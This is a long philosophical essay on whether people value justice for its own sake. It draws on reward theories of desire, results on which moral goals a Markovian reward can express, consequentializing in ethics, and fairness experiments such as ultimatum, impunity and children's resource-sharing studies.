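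*The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (Pober, 2024) gives the example of Juan, an inexperienced dancer. Juan matches his partner's step, and she smiles. If his brain responds with a positive learning signal, he becomes more likely to step that way again, and the smile counts as a reward. He probably wants the smile because it shows approval, which he wants for its own sake.

Similarly, suppose an overseer settles a dispute and thinks, "Justice has been done." The overseer wants justice for its own sake if this thought produces a learning signal that strengthens whatever led to the settlement. Otherwise they do not, even if they speak passionately about justice.

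Arpaly and Schroeder distinguish between wanting something for itself, as a means, and as an instance of something else. An overseer might want an even split to prevent complaints, or because it is what justice amounts to in this case. An overseer who wanted the even split as an instance of justice should want a different split after learning that one worker did four times as much work. One who only wanted to avoid complaints will ask who is likely to complain.

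On this theory, a desire need not move a person to act or give them pleasure, although it usually does both. The theory suits the desire for justice well, because people can want justice even when they can do nothing about it. For example, someone reading about a prisoner executed two centuries ago may want the trial to have been fair. The theory also allows people to keep their desires while they sleep. Schroeder describes a lasting desire as a way the reward system is organised, and Pober compares it to a light bulb that is wired to a switch but not lit.

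The theory also has the odd implication, noted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that a creature that could neither move nor feel would have desires if it could represent things and learn from them in the right way. Peter Carruthers argues in *Pleasure and Desire*, on The Brains Blog, that philosophers should explain desire through pleasure. If he is right, a person's desire for justice may depend on how good the thought of justice feels, and wanting justice would be closer to liking it than Schroeder allows.

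Pober agrees that desire is linked to the reward system but thinks Arpaly and Schroeder chose the wrong part of it. They identify desire with the system's registering of current reward, while Pober identifies it with the system's prediction of future reward. In Pober's example, Marge expects to hate frog legs, tries them out of politeness and loves them. The original theory seems to imply that she wanted them all along, whereas on Pober's version she starts to want them once her reward system predicts that they will be good. Similarly, if a revolutionary spends years fighting for a just society and finds it dull when it arrives, the original theory seems to imply that they never wanted justice, while Pober can say that they did.

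Both versions give a condition for wanting justice, but neither is evidence that anyone meets it. For example, when the overseer's dispute ends well, the learning signal might come from the thought that justice has been done or from relief that the shouting has stopped.

### How broad ideals reach particular choices

Psychologists who study core values start from what people say matters to them. Shalom Schwartz found that people in many cultures recognise the same ten values, including security, tradition, power and benevolence, but rank them differently. The closest of the ten to justice is probably universalism, which includes tolerance and concern for the welfare of all people.

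Brosch and Sander (2013), in *Neurocognitive mechanisms underlying value-based decision-making*, ask how such a general ideal affects a particular choice. Earlier researchers had suggested that core values work indirectly, by changing people's beliefs and norms or by making them want to act consistently. Brosch and Sander propose that core values also change how rewarding each option is.

Suppose a worker offers two overseers a bribe for an 8/2 split. An overseer who cares mostly about personal success might value the bribe at +3 and the unfairness at −1, for a total of +2. One who ranks universalism highly might value the bribe at +2 and the unfairness at −5, for a total of −3. The second overseer refuses because the offer is unattractive, without needing to consult a principle. This is a version of the claim that people find things rewarding or unpleasant because of how just they think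 those things are.

Brosch and Sander's main evidence is a study in which people could gain money for themselves or give some to a charity they had chosen. Those with more self-centred values gave less and had a stronger response in the ventral striatum when they received money. However, activity in the striatum fell when participants decided to donate, whereas two earlier studies had found that it rose. Brosch and Sander attribute the difference to the studies' methods, such as whether the analysis counted the donor's own loss. The study therefore supports the claim that selfish people find money more rewarding, but it is weaker evidence that generous people find giving rewarding.

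It is also unclear whether people's values shape what they find rewarding or the reverse. Brosch and Sander suggest that people who find personal gain especially rewarding may choose it so often that they come to endorse self-centred values. If so, a person's core values may partly summarise what they already found rewarding. The same could be true of justice. An overseer who has always disliked scenes over unequal shares might infer from this that they care about fairness.

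People can sincerely endorse an ideal without it affecting their behaviour much. Brosch and Sander note that many people say protecting the environment is important to them but do not consistently act that way. They also warn that all the brain studies they review used financial decisions. Their way of measuring core values raises another difficulty because participants in one study rated how important it was to them to do things like "correcting injustice", which is an action. Someone could rate it highly because they enjoy fighting injustice rather than because they value justice itself.

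### Value on concepts and on thoughts

In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, Sotala (2016) sought a definition of human values that designers could use to build AI systems that learn them. Sotala defines values as concepts that group together situations in which people have received rewards. These concepts carry a positive or negative feeling, and people come to value both the concepts and the situations they cover for their own sake. Sotala also claims that situations are valuable because they fall under these concepts.

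The argument starts from the fact that no two situations are exactly alike, so a learner must treat some of them as the same to use what it has learned. If one situation brings a reward and four others each lead to it in a single step, Sotala expects the learner to develop a common concept for the four, because they are equally promising. In an artificial agent that learned to play the video game Space Invaders, the internal representations of two screens were likewise close together if the screens had similar value, even when they looked quite different.

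But a concept like justice needs more than a set of things with similar value. A child may find a fair share and a bowl of ice cream equally rewarding without confusing them. The concept must also include some description of what makes a division fair, and the child has to get this from somewhere. Sotala acknowledges other gaps in the theory. It is not yet specific enough to make new predictions, and it would not have predicted that less emotional people make more utilitarian judgments in moral dilemmas.

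The essay *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023) suggests where the description comes from. It proposes that people learn value concepts mainly from language, by picking up which ideas go together, and that these concepts then become linked to feelings and rewards. A girl could learn what justice is from stories in which villains cheat and heroes share, before she has ever divided anything herself. This explains better than Sotala's account how people who have had different rewards come to share a concept. The essay is speculative and warns that it is almost certainly wrong in many details.

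This view draws much of its inspiration from Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who writes about how the brain produces motivation. In Byrnes's view, the brain evaluates the thought a person is having, and the thought gets value from the concepts in it. An overseer might think, "I'll split the tokens evenly, because that's fair," or "I'll split the tokens evenly, because I always give in." The action and its outcome are the same, but the first thought is more appealing. People who argue about whether to call a payment "compensation" or "a handout" seem to assume this effect.

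If moral value attaches to abstract ideas, people may be able to make an action more attractive by describing it differently. For example, an overseer who wants to favour a friend can think of it as "rewarding loyalty". The value the overseer attaches to justice may then help them feel good about what they were going to do anyway. But wanting justice should sometimes make a person check instead whether the flattering description is true.

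### Justice as one more feature of states

Someone who thinks that people value states can accept most of this and deny that it requires a new view. They can treat justice as a feature that some states have and others lack, like the number of tokens or the number of complaints. A standard formula gives the reward of a state s as a weighted sum of its features:

R(s) = Σ w·φ(s)

Here each φ(s) measures how much of some feature the state has, and w is how much the person cares about that feature. On this account, valuing justice just means giving it a positive weight. Suppose an overseer gives each token the workers hold a weight of 0.5, each complaint a weight of −1 and justice a weight of 4. An even split has a value of 0.5 × 10 + 4 = 9, and an 8/2 split between equals that provokes one complaint has a value of 5 − 1 = 4. If the overseer does not care about justice, its weight is 0, so the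 even split has a value of 5 and the 8/2 split still has a value of 4.

This deflationary reply fits well with the claim that people find situations rewarding because they see them as just. It also covers a special case of the setpoint theory. Juechems and Summerfield point out that if distances along each dimension add up, and a person's inner state does not drift by itself, reward reduces to a weighted sum of what an option provides. The reply explains less well why a voter likes the word "justice" in the title of a bill, since the word can please them without any state of the world being just.

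Most of the difficulty is in φ. *A computational theory of learning moral weights* (Spiteri, Maier and Lieder, 2026) addresses how people come to have the weights, but a weight on justice is useless to someone who cannot tell which states are just. Counting tokens is easy, but to recognise a just division, the overseer has to consider who did the work, what they were promised and perhaps how the decision was made. If the defender says that the overseer recognises just states by applying the concept of justice, the theory again includes that concept and relies on it for most of the explanation.

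The defender can point out that people recognise other abstract features quickly. According to appraisal theories of emotion, which Sotala discusses, people feel sad when they judge that they have permanently lost something valuable. A death, a break-up and the theft of a bicycle have no physical feature in common, yet people seldom need a theory of loss to respond to them. Perhaps they detect unfairness in the same way. This is plausible for simple cases, such as a child who gets less cake than a brother, but less so for a dispute over inheritance, where people may argue for years about whether the will is just and change their minds more than once.

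Another problem is where the list of features comes from. Aronowitz argues that people don't derive it only from what they already value, though in principle they could, since it is useful to notice whatever affects one's rewards. Several independent influences shape how people divide up situations, so the division is part of how they value things. An overseer who has never thought of the workers' shares as just or unjust has no such feature to put a weight on. Giving them the concept may change what they value, even if every weight they had before stays the same.

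People also revise their concepts. Sotala describes how American law once gave landowners control of everything above their land to an indefinite height, so flying over someone's land would have been trespassing. After the invention of the aeroplane, Congress declared the airways public, and in 1946 the Supreme Court upheld the decision. Sotala suggests that the change was acceptable because landowners lost little and a new kind of travel became possible. If people had simply valued the feature "controls all the air above", they would have felt the change as an enormous loss.

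Similarly, an overseer who has always thought that justice means equal shares may be persuaded by a worker that it means shares in proportion to effort. If the weight was on equal shares, the overseer would have to learn from scratch to care about proportionality. If it was on justice, whatever that turns out to be, they could immediately start objecting to equal pay for unequal work. The deflationary formula can describe this second case only if φ can change with the overseer's understanding of justice while w stays the same.

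## Whether the views can be translated into one another

If justice can be a feature of a state of the world, almost anything can. Someone who hates lying can say that they hate states in which they have lied. Someone who wants equal holdings can say that they value acts that lead to equal holdings. The dispute may therefore be only about notation, as when one person gives a temperature in Celsius and another in Fahrenheit.

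Some translations take little work. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, point out that one can turn any fixed rule for acting in each state into a reward by giving +1 for the act the rule prescribes and −1 for every other act. An overseer who follows the rule "split evenly after equal work" then looks like someone who finds even splits rewarding.

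An agent that maximises this reward will follow the rule perfectly. But splitting the ten tokens 6/4 earns the same reward as splitting them 10/0, −1, because both break the rule. Most people who believe in equal shares would think 10/0 much worse. The translation preserves what they would choose but not how they would rank the alternatives, so a good translation has to do more than pick out the right choice.

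### One prize, two rounds

The simple translation also assumes that the right act depends only on the present state. Suppose an overseer gives one prize in each of two rounds, to worker A or worker B, and thinks the result is fair only if each wins once. If the reward depends only on who gets the prize in the current round, it can take only two values, R(A) and R(B).

For "A then B" to beat "A, A", we need

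R(A) + R(B) > R(A) + R(A), so R(B) > R(A)

and for "A then B" to beat "B, B", we need

R(A) + R(B) > R(B) + R(B), so R(A) > R(B)

These cannot both be true, so no choice of numbers works. Discounting the second round doesn't help, because each comparison changes the winner of only one round and still depends on whether R(A) or R(B) is larger.

A reward that depends on the round can make one fair sequence the best, but it cannot rank both fair sequences above both unfair ones. If the overseer rewards giving A the prize in round one and B the prize in round two, "A then B" is the best sequence, but "B then A", which is just as fair, is the worst. Changing the numbers doesn't help, because the two fair sequences together contain a prize for A and a prize for B in each round, and so do the two unfair ones. The two pairs therefore always have the same total reward.

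The problem disappears if the overseer remembers who won last. The reward can then be 1 for giving the prize to someone other than the last winner, and 0 otherwise.

| Sequence | Reward in round one | Reward in round two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B, then A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A, A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An *augmented state* is a state description that includes facts about the past, such as the last winner. "B wins after A" and "B wins after B" are then different states and can have different rewards. A value on an action can likewise be turned into a value on a state, if the state includes the fact that the action happened.

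### How much memory fairness needs

Remembering only the last winner is enough for two rounds but not for four. "A, B, B, A" earns a reward of 2 and "A, B, A, B" earns 3, although both give each worker two prizes. An overseer who cares only about equal totals would have to remember how many prizes each worker has won.

*Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2023) shows that even the totals may not be enough to judge fairness. It compares two plans that each deliver 40,000 doses of vaccine to country A and 40,000 to country B over four months. In one plan, A gets 20,000 in each of the first two months and B gets the same in the last two. In the other, each country gets 10,000 every month. Halfway through the first plan, A has received 40,000 doses and B has received none. Someone who cares about fairness over time must decide whether to compare the countries only at the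 end, at regular intervals or at every moment.

They also prove that a limited memory is enough exactly when the measure of how well each person is doing can take only a fixed number of values, and a simple machine with a fixed number of internal settings can track which value applies. Whose turn it is meets this condition, because the machine needs only one setting per person. The number of prizes each worker has won in an endless series does not meet it, because the totals can grow without limit.

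Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, suggest letting old prizes fade. The overseer keeps a score for each worker and updates it every round:

new score = γₚ × old score + latest prize

If γₚ is 0.9 and a prize counts as 1, the score cannot exceed 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, however long the series lasts. With γₚ = 1 the overseer forgets nothing, and with γₚ = 0 only the present round counts.

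How fast the overseer forgets also affects who wins. If Alice works alone for ten rounds and wins every prize before Bob joins, an overseer who forgets nothing and always favours the worker with the lower score will give Bob the next ten prizes. With γₚ = 0.9, Alice's score is about 6.5 when Bob arrives and keeps fading, so Bob overtakes her after five prizes. Kumar and Yeoh think that full compensation could be unfair to Alice, who won her prizes when nobody else was there. Two overseers who both want equal scores may therefore disagree about who should get the next prize because they forget at different rates. Adding memory to a state is a way to rewrite a moral view, but each kind of memory produces a somewhat different view.

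### Goals that a reward can and cannot express

The prize example is part of a wider debate about the *reward hypothesis*, which holds that all goals amount to maximising the expected total of a single number. Much of the debate concerns *Markovian* rewards, which depend only on the current state and action.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that no Markovian reward can express certain tasks. One is to walk across a grid always in the same direction, whichever direction that is, when the state includes only the walker's position and not the direction they came from. Another is to take each of two actions once, in either order, which has the same structure as the fair prizes. When the researchers generated random tasks in small artificial environments, they found inexpressible ones under nearly all conditions. Such tasks are therefore not rare,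 though random tasks may be quite unlike the things people want.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) works out which goals can be expressed as rewards. It starts from a person's preferences between whole histories, and between gambles on histories. If these preferences meet four standard conditions of rational choice, a reward that depends on the whole history can always express them. The reward for each step is the amount by which it raises the value of the history so far. For example, suppose a history has a value of 1 when each worker has won once and 0 otherwise. Giving B the second prize then earns a reward of 1 if A won the first and 0 if B did.

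For a Markovian reward, preferences must also meet a fifth condition. Roughly, past events may make the difference between two possible futures matter less, but they must not reverse which future is better. The overseer with two prizes breaks this condition, because they want B to win next if A has won, and A to win next if B has. Adding the last winner to the state solves the problem, because the two futures compared after A wins are then different from the two compared after B wins.

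Memory helps less when a goal breaks one of the four standard conditions. One condition, independence, rules out preferring a gamble to each of its possible results. But someone may well think it fairer to toss a coin for an 8/2 split than to choose which worker gets the larger share. If the two 8/2 divisions have rewards x and y, the toss has a value of 0.5x + 0.5y, which cannot be higher than both.

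Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove a more general result about agents with several goals, such as the welfare of each worker. A Markovian reward can reproduce such an agent's ranking of policies only if the ranking comes from a weighted sum of the goals. This excludes an overseer who ranks policies by how much the worse-off worker can expect. If the overseer favours one worker, the other can expect two tokens, while a coin toss lets both expect five, so the overseer ranks the toss higher. A translator can still reproduce this ranking by treating "toss a coin" as an action with a reward of its own, but the reward then no longer depends only on who ends up with what.

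Absolute prohibitions are difficult to translate for a different reason. Suppose an overseer wants as many tokens as possible but would never cheat a worker, however many tokens it produced. If we represent this with a reward of −1,000 for cheating, the overseer will take a one-in-a-thousand risk of cheating someone to gain two tokens, since the expected loss is only 1. A larger finite penalty only reduces the acceptable risk. With an infinite penalty, a 1% risk and a 90% risk both have a value of minus infinity, so the overseer has no reason to prefer the smaller one. Skalse and Abate prove that no Markovian reward can give one goal strict priority over another, except in trivial cases.

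Some people also have values that they cannot compare. A judge may be unable to say whether a just sentence is better than a merciful one. This is different from finding them equally good, because then a slight improvement to the merciful sentence would make it the better one, and the judge may still be unable to say that it is. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that anyone who writes goals as a single reward must assume that all values are comparable. This is because two numbers are always either equal or one is higher than the other.

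Skalse and Abate's most interesting examples are about what is possible rather than what happens, such as the instruction always to be able to return to the starting point, whether or not one ever does. A moral equivalent might be that workers should always be able to appeal. In any particular workshop, one could list the situations in which an appeal is possible and reward the overseer for staying within them. But if the manager who hears appeals leaves, the list becomes wrong, although the overseer's goal is the same. Skalse and Abate prove that such a translation exists for each individual environment, but that no single reward works in all of them unless the goal didn't really depend on what was possible.

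All these results are about precisely stated goals. They show that certain moral views cannot be written as a simple reward, but not that anyone holds those views in a consistent form. Bowling and colleagues, for instance, set aside the evidence that people's choices often violate the standard conditions.

### End states, histories and promises

Philosophers have long argued about similar translations. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick contrasted two kinds of principle of justice. *End-state principles* judge a distribution by its present pattern, so if it is just for me to have ten and you five, it is also just for you to have ten and me five. According to *historical principles*, it matters how people came to have what they have. Nozick's best-known example is the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain. If a million fans each freely pay 25 cents to see him play, he ends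 up $250,000 richer. Nozick thought this could be just even if it broke a pattern that, before the season, everyone had considered just.

One can write a historical principle as a ranking of states if the states include the origin of everything people own, but this requires a great deal of memory. An overseer applying an end-state principle to ten tokens only has to count them, but one applying Nozick's historical principle has to know where each token came from and whether the person who passed it on had a right to it.

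Philosophers call a similar strategy for whole moral theories *consequentializing*. It turns a theory into a ranking of outcomes and an instruction to bring about the best one available. *Consequentialize This* (Brown 2011) quotes James Dreier's recipe, which is to take whatever features of an action the theory treats as important and build them into the consequences. If the theory forbids breaking promises, a broken promise becomes a bad consequence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* explains that this works because defenders of the strategy count everything that would be true if someone did the act, including the act itself, as part of its outcome.

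The encyclopedia gives a harder case, in which Abe can prevent Bert and Carl from breaking their promises by breaking one himself. If every broken promise counts as −1, Abe should break his, since −1 is better than −2. But many people think he should keep his promise. To get this result, consequentializers usually give each person their own ranking. If Abe's broken promise counts as −3 in his ranking, and other people's still count as −1, he should keep his promise. Portmore (2007) argues in *Consequentializing moral theories* that one can consequentialize any plausible theory with adjustments like this.

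Brown thinks there are three limits on which moral theories can be translated into consequentialism. If consequentialism means that there is one ranking of outcomes and everyone should bring about the best outcome in it, it cannot include a theory that gives Abe and Bert different aims. It also cannot include a theory with genuine moral dilemmas, in which everything a person could do is wrong, because one of a few ranked outcomes will always be at least as good as the rest. The third limit, dominance, requires roughly that the right choices in different situations fit together into a single ranking. Howard disputes the first limit in *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View*, arguing that a theory can forbid Abe to break his promise while using a value that is the same for everyone. Paul Hurley goes further than Brown and argues that even standard versions of Aristotelian and Kantian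 ethics resist translation into consequentialism.

The need for personal rankings is a small problem for moral psychology. Rewards in reinforcement learning already belong to one agent, so it is not odd for Abe to mind his own broken promises more than other people's. Dilemmas are a bigger problem. People who have made incompatible promises often feel that they will do wrong whatever they do. It is easier for a reward to represent which promise they should keep than to represent their feeling that keeping it is still wrong.

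Two theories may differ even if they reach all the same verdicts. Brown compares such a match to hiring someone to paint your red house blue, only for them to build a blue copy next door. The encyclopedia's example is a theory on which lying is wrong because God forbids it. Its consequentialist copy also forbids lying, but because outcomes in which one breaks a commandment rank lower. Brown solves this for the consequentializer by defining "the good" as whatever people ought to maximise. This makes the copy count as the original, but it uses "good" in a technical sense. S. A. Schroeder, in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, therefore separates whether one can rewrite a theory this way from whether one should.

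### Whether the division into states is itself a value

Every translation above adds something to the state, such as the last winner, a score, the origin of a token or a broken promise. If Aronowitz is right that how a person divides the world into states is part of what they value, then a translation that changes the states also changes the values.

Aronowitz's argument begins with a case where the division is not a value. An engineer builds three robots for hedge mazes, one to trim the hedges, one to find the way out and one to clear the paths. The engineer decides what to reward each robot for, then gives it the simplest map that lets it do its job well. The trimmer needs to know how high the hedges are, while the one looking for the exit needs only a flat plan. You could probably guess each robot's job from its map, but the maps add nothing to the rewards, because the engineer derived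 the maps from the rewards.

People do not get their divisions this way. In one experiment that Aronowitz describes, French and German speakers watched videos and pressed a key whenever they thought a new event had begun. French speakers were more likely than German speakers to press it when someone changed direction, which is when French tends to use a new verb. Other divisions come from a person's past, as with Masha, the former believer who still sorts lunches into meat and dairy. Aronowitz therefore treats such divisions as a separate part of valuing.

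This changes what it means to correct someone. Aronowitz imagines Hamza, who always picks the option he thinks is best for birds. When he buys windows, he compares single and double panes, although he knows a visible coating does far more to stop birds from flying into the glass. On the usual view, Hamza values birds but has reasoned badly about windows. Aronowitz thinks that if Hamza keeps making such mistakes, he is ambivalent about birds, and that he could become consistent either by paying more attention to what harms them or by caring about them less.

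Some divisions are probably not values. French speakers presumably do not care more than Germans about changes of direction, and a burglar who keeps track of a guard's rounds does not value the guard. Hamza's mistake also looks more like carelessness than mixed feelings, at least the first few times. But the divisions a person makes still limit which values can guide their choices, and this makes translation harder. If an overseer never notices who won last, turn-taking cannot guide their choices. Adding the last winner to their states makes it possible to write down a fair policy, but it also assumes that they notice who won last, which they may not.

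### Where a translation breaks down

Sometimes the views differ only in notation. "It is bad to play favourites" and "it is bad to have played favourites" could both describe the same person, who remembers the same things and would make the same choices in every situation. The views differ in substance when a translation matches a person's choices only in familiar cases.

Two overseers have each alternated a prize between A and B for ten rounds. One remembers only who won last, and the other keeps a tally. B falls ill for three rounds, and A wins all three prizes. When B returns, the overseer who remembers only the last winner gives B one prize and goes back to alternating, so B never catches up. The overseer with the tally gives B three in a row. Until B fell ill, the same reward function could have described both overseers.

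The views may also differ on new kinds of cases. If the workshop introduces night shifts, an overseer whose values are all attached to giving prizes has no opinion about who should work them. An overseer who values equal turns will want A and B to share the shifts, even if they have never had to assign one before. A translator could add a reward for sharing night shifts, but would have to know in advance what that overseer would think about each new case.

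The views can also predict different reactions to new information. Suppose A won the last prize but it got lost in the post. An overseer who wants each worker to have the same number of prizes will send A another as soon as they find out. One who has stored a low value for giving A two prizes in a row may hesitate, like the sated rat that keeps pressing the lever. If we translated the second overseer's values into a preference for equal prizes, we would predict the wrong reaction.

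The same goes for the two theories about lying. A believer who refuses to lie because God forbids it and a colleague who thinks lies make the world worse may behave identically for years. But if the believer loses their faith, they lose that reason not to lie, while the colleague's reason is unaffected. The believer might still refuse to lie, perhaps from habit or because they had come to care about honesty for its own sake, and one would need to change more facts to find out which.

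## Whether people judge the outcome or how it came about

Experimenters can keep how much money each person ends up with the same and change only how those amounts came about. If people react differently, they must care about more than the final amounts. Many of these experiments use the ultimatum game, because a responder gives up money by refusing an offer.

### What else the proposer could have offered

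In *On the Nature of Fair Behavior* (1999, published in a journal in 2003), the economists Armin Falk, Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher presented the same offer in four versions of the game. In each version, the proposer chose between two divisions. One always gave eight to the proposer and two to the responder (8/2), while the other varied. The 45 responders said in advance whether they would refuse 8/2 in each version.

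| The proposer's other option (proposer/responder) | Responders who refused 8/2 |
|---|---|
| 5/5 | 44% |
| 2/8 | 27% |
| 8/2 (no real choice) | 18% |
| 10/0 | 9% |

A responder who looks only at the final amounts should refuse 8/2 in every version or in none, so the refusal rate should be the same in all four. A responder who has stored a low value for "offering 8/2" should also react the same way each time. The proposer breaks the rule "offer an equal split if you can" only in the first version. A responder who reacts only to intentions has no reason to refuse when both options are 8/2, because the proposer had no other choice.

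None of these predictions fits all the responders. Eight of the 45 refused when the proposer had no choice, and four refused even when the only alternative would have left them with nothing. These few may simply have disliked having less than the proposer. But 20 refused when the proposer could have offered an even split, so the alternatives mattered to many more people. However, each responder answered all four versions, which may have encouraged them to draw distinctions they would not have made had they seen only one.

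People may also have been judging the proposer's character rather than the intention behind the offer, though on either explanation they used the offer to learn about the proposer. *The Economics of Fairness, Reciprocity and Altruism* (Fehr and Schmidt, 2005) describes David Levine's theory that people are kind to those they think are good and hostile to those they think are selfish or spiteful. Choosing 8/2 is a sign of greed when the alternative is 5/5, but not when it is 10/0. Railton's students seem to have judged the friend in Footbridge in a similar way.

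### When dice decide

Sally Blount's *When Social Outcomes Aren't Fair* (1995) asked responders to state the smallest share of $10 they would accept. Their minimum averaged $2.91 when the offer came from another participant who would keep the rest, $2.08 when it came from a third person with nothing to gain, and $1.20 when it came from a chance device. Responders who minded only the gap between the two amounts would have named the same figure each time.

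Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2000), in *Testing theories of fairness*, found two problems with Blount's design. First, responders who faced a human proposer, unlike those who faced chance, had made an offer of their own before learning their role, so they had already put themselves in a proposer's position. Second, one condition had no proposers. The experimenters made up the offers, and some participants may have noticed.

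Their own experiment avoided both problems. Two players, A and B, each started with 12 points, each worth one Swiss franc. A could take up to 6 points from B or give B up to 6, and the experimenters tripled any gift. B could then give A points or spend points to punish A, who lost three points for each one B spent. Before learning A's move, B had to say how they would respond to every move A could make.

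In one group, A chose a move. In the other, an experimenter went to each B's seat and threw two ten-sided dice to determine A's move. The odds of each move matched how often people had chosen it in an earlier experiment. B saw these odds in both groups, since people might get angry at odds that are unfavorable to them. The first group had 33 people in B's role and the second had 23. The table gives the average effect of B's response on A's points.

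| A's move | When A decided | When dice decided |
|---|---|---|
| Takes 6 | −8.1 | −1.4 |
| Takes 3 | −4.7 | −2.3 |
| Does nothing | −0.9 | −0.8 |
| Gives 3 | +2.6 | −0.3 |
| Gives 6 | +6.6 | +1.4 |

The responses differ most after the most extreme moves. If A takes 6, A has 18 points and B has 6. Each point B spends on punishment narrows the gap by two, so in Fehr and Schmidt's 1999 model anyone with α above 1/2 should spend all six, leaving both players with nothing. About a quarter of the Bs spent all six when A had chosen the move. When dice had determined it, about three quarters did not punish A at all, although the gap was the same.

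If people responded only to intentions, B would not reward or punish A when dice decided what A did. The evidence against that prediction is weaker. For each extra point that A gave, B's average response rose by 1.2 points when A decided and by 0.3 when the dice did, and the second figure is only marginally significant. Seven of the 23 Bs in the dice condition never rewarded or punished A, while every B in the other condition did so at least once. Falk and colleagues conclude that both outcomes and intentions matter, but these figures suggest that intentions matter much more.

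Falk and Fischbacher had already built a model that includes both. In simplified form,

utility = money + ρ × kindness × response

where kindness is negative for a mean offer, the response is how much one helps or hurts the other player, and ρ is how much one cares about returning like for like. If both kindness and response are negative, their product is positive, so it can be satisfying to hurt someone who was mean. If nobody chose the offer, its kindness counts for less.

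An 8/2 offer has a kindness of 2 − 8 = −6. Refusing it costs the proposer 8, so for a responder with ρ = 0.1, refusing is worth 0.1 × (−6) × (−8) = 4.8, more than the 2 from accepting. If kindness counts for only a quarter as much when the offer comes from dice, refusing is worth 1.2, and the responder accepts. Fehr and Schmidt accept that such a model can fit the data better than theirs, but note that it is much more complex. It also contains the pure outcome and pure intention theories as special cases, so it would be surprising if it fitted worse.

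### Refusing money without hurting anyone

A responder in the ultimatum game can refuse an offer because they want to make the shares equal, punish the proposer or avoid taking part in an unfair deal. The impunity game helps separate these motives because a responder who refuses gets nothing, but the proposer still keeps their own share. In the private version, the proposer never finds out about the refusal.

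The proposer keeps eight either way, so refusing widens the gap for anyone who dislikes having less. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, where α measures the strength of that dislike, accepting two out of ten gives a utility of 2 − 6α and refusing gives 0 − 8α. Accepting is better by 2 + 2α, however large α is. Spite doesn't explain a refusal either, since it costs the proposer nothing.

Yet many people do refuse. Capraro and Rodriguez-Lara (2025), in *Moral preferences in ultimatum and impunity games*, asked 1,542 people online for the lowest offer they would accept out of ten cents. The average was 3.96 cents in the ultimatum game and 3.08 in the impunity game, where 32% insisted on half. All of them had passed a comprehension test. The sums were tiny, so people could express disapproval by refusing at little cost, but they still needed a reason to refuse.

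A second experiment, with 1,030 people, tested whether the motive was moral. Half were told to decide by what they thought was morally right. This instruction had no significant effect in the ultimatum game, but in the impunity game it raised the lowest offer people would accept, on average, from 3.39 to 4.23 cents, and the share of people who demanded half rose from 37% to 56%. Apparently many people think it is right to turn down an unfair share even if this changes nothing for the proposer. They may also have guessed that the experimenters wanted them to be strict, but that would not explain why people who weren't given the instruction refused offers too.

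The results from a questionnaire on moral values are harder to interpret. People who put more weight on group loyalty, authority and purity set higher minimums in both games. People who put more weight on care and fairness set lower minimums in the impunity game. Capraro and Rodriguez-Lara suggest that people in this second group think more about consequences and saw no point in a refusal that would not affect the proposer. This analysis was exploratory, but it is a reason not to treat every refusal as evidence that people value fairness.

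Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2025), in *Social preferences or moral concerns*, come to a different conclusion about the ultimatum game. In their model, people refuse positive offers only if they are spiteful, and morality merely strengthens this. A person's "degree of morality", κ, is the weight they give to what would happen if everyone used the same strategy as they do. A responder accepts an offer y out of ten if

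(1 − κ)y − α(10 − 2y) ≥ 0

when money has constant value, and provided that they would offer at least as much themselves as they demand. Solving for y gives the lowest acceptable offer:

y = 10α / (1 − κ + 2α)

With α = 0.2 and κ = 0, the smallest offer the responder accepts is 1.4, so they accept an 8/2 split. With κ = 0.5, the minimum rises to 2.2, so they refuse that split. With α = 0, the minimum is zero for any κ below 1, so a moral person without spite accepts every offer.

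The disagreement is partly about words. "Spite" here means a dislike of being behind, represented by the same α that Fehr and Schmidt used for a concern for fairness. κ makes people stricter because it reduces the weight on their own money, so the money they lose by refusing matters less to them. The model leaves out reciprocity, so it cannot explain why a responder would refuse because the proposer was greedy. It also predicts the same response to an offer set by dice as to one made by a person.

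Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe cite Capraro and Rodriguez-Lara's finding that moral values are linked to higher demands as support for their own model. That study's ultimatum game results do support it. The model was not designed for the impunity game, but under its utility function, nobody with a positive α would gain by refusing in that game.

They also used 96 people's choices in other games to predict what they would do in the ultimatum game. Two groups were predicted to refuse some positive offers. One, 29% of the sample, would give away nearly 40% of a sum they could divide freely, and the other, 38%, would give away nothing. This fits earlier evidence that both generous and selfish people refuse low offers, so a refusal is weak evidence of someone's motive. The exact numbers are less useful, because the predicted lowest acceptable offer averages 3% of the sum, compared with 33%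 in the earlier experiment they use for comparison.

### Spare erasers and fair spinners

Children's treatment of inequality also depends on how it arises. Alex Shaw and Kristina Olson (2012), in *Children Discard a Resource to Avoid Inequity*, told six- to eight-year-olds about two boys who deserved some erasers for cleaning their room. Each boy got two, leaving one over. The child could give it to one of the boys or have the experimenter throw it away, and the children mostly chose to have it thrown away. They would even give up a spare item that they could have had themselves.

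Someone who wants children to have as many erasers as possible should prefer 3/2 to 2/2, while someone who dislikes inequality enough should prefer 2/2. When one boy had done more work, the children were willing to give him the extra eraser. Without that result, the experiment would look like good evidence that children value equal holdings.

In *Fairness as Partiality Aversion* (2014), Shaw and Olson let children use a spinner to decide which of two recipients got a spare item. Children were more willing to create inequality when the spinner gave both recipients an equal chance than when it favoured one of them. Either spinner leaves one recipient with three items and the other with two, so a child who cares only about equal holdings should object to both. Shaw and Olson think that children dislike partiality rather than inequality itself, and that they throw the spare item away because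 giving it to one person looks like taking sides.

This explains both experiments with one motive, but it doesn't settle whether children mind being partial or only mind appearing partial. A child who picks the fair spinner may just want to avoid blame. Testing this would require letting children favour someone in a way that nobody, including the experimenter, could detect.

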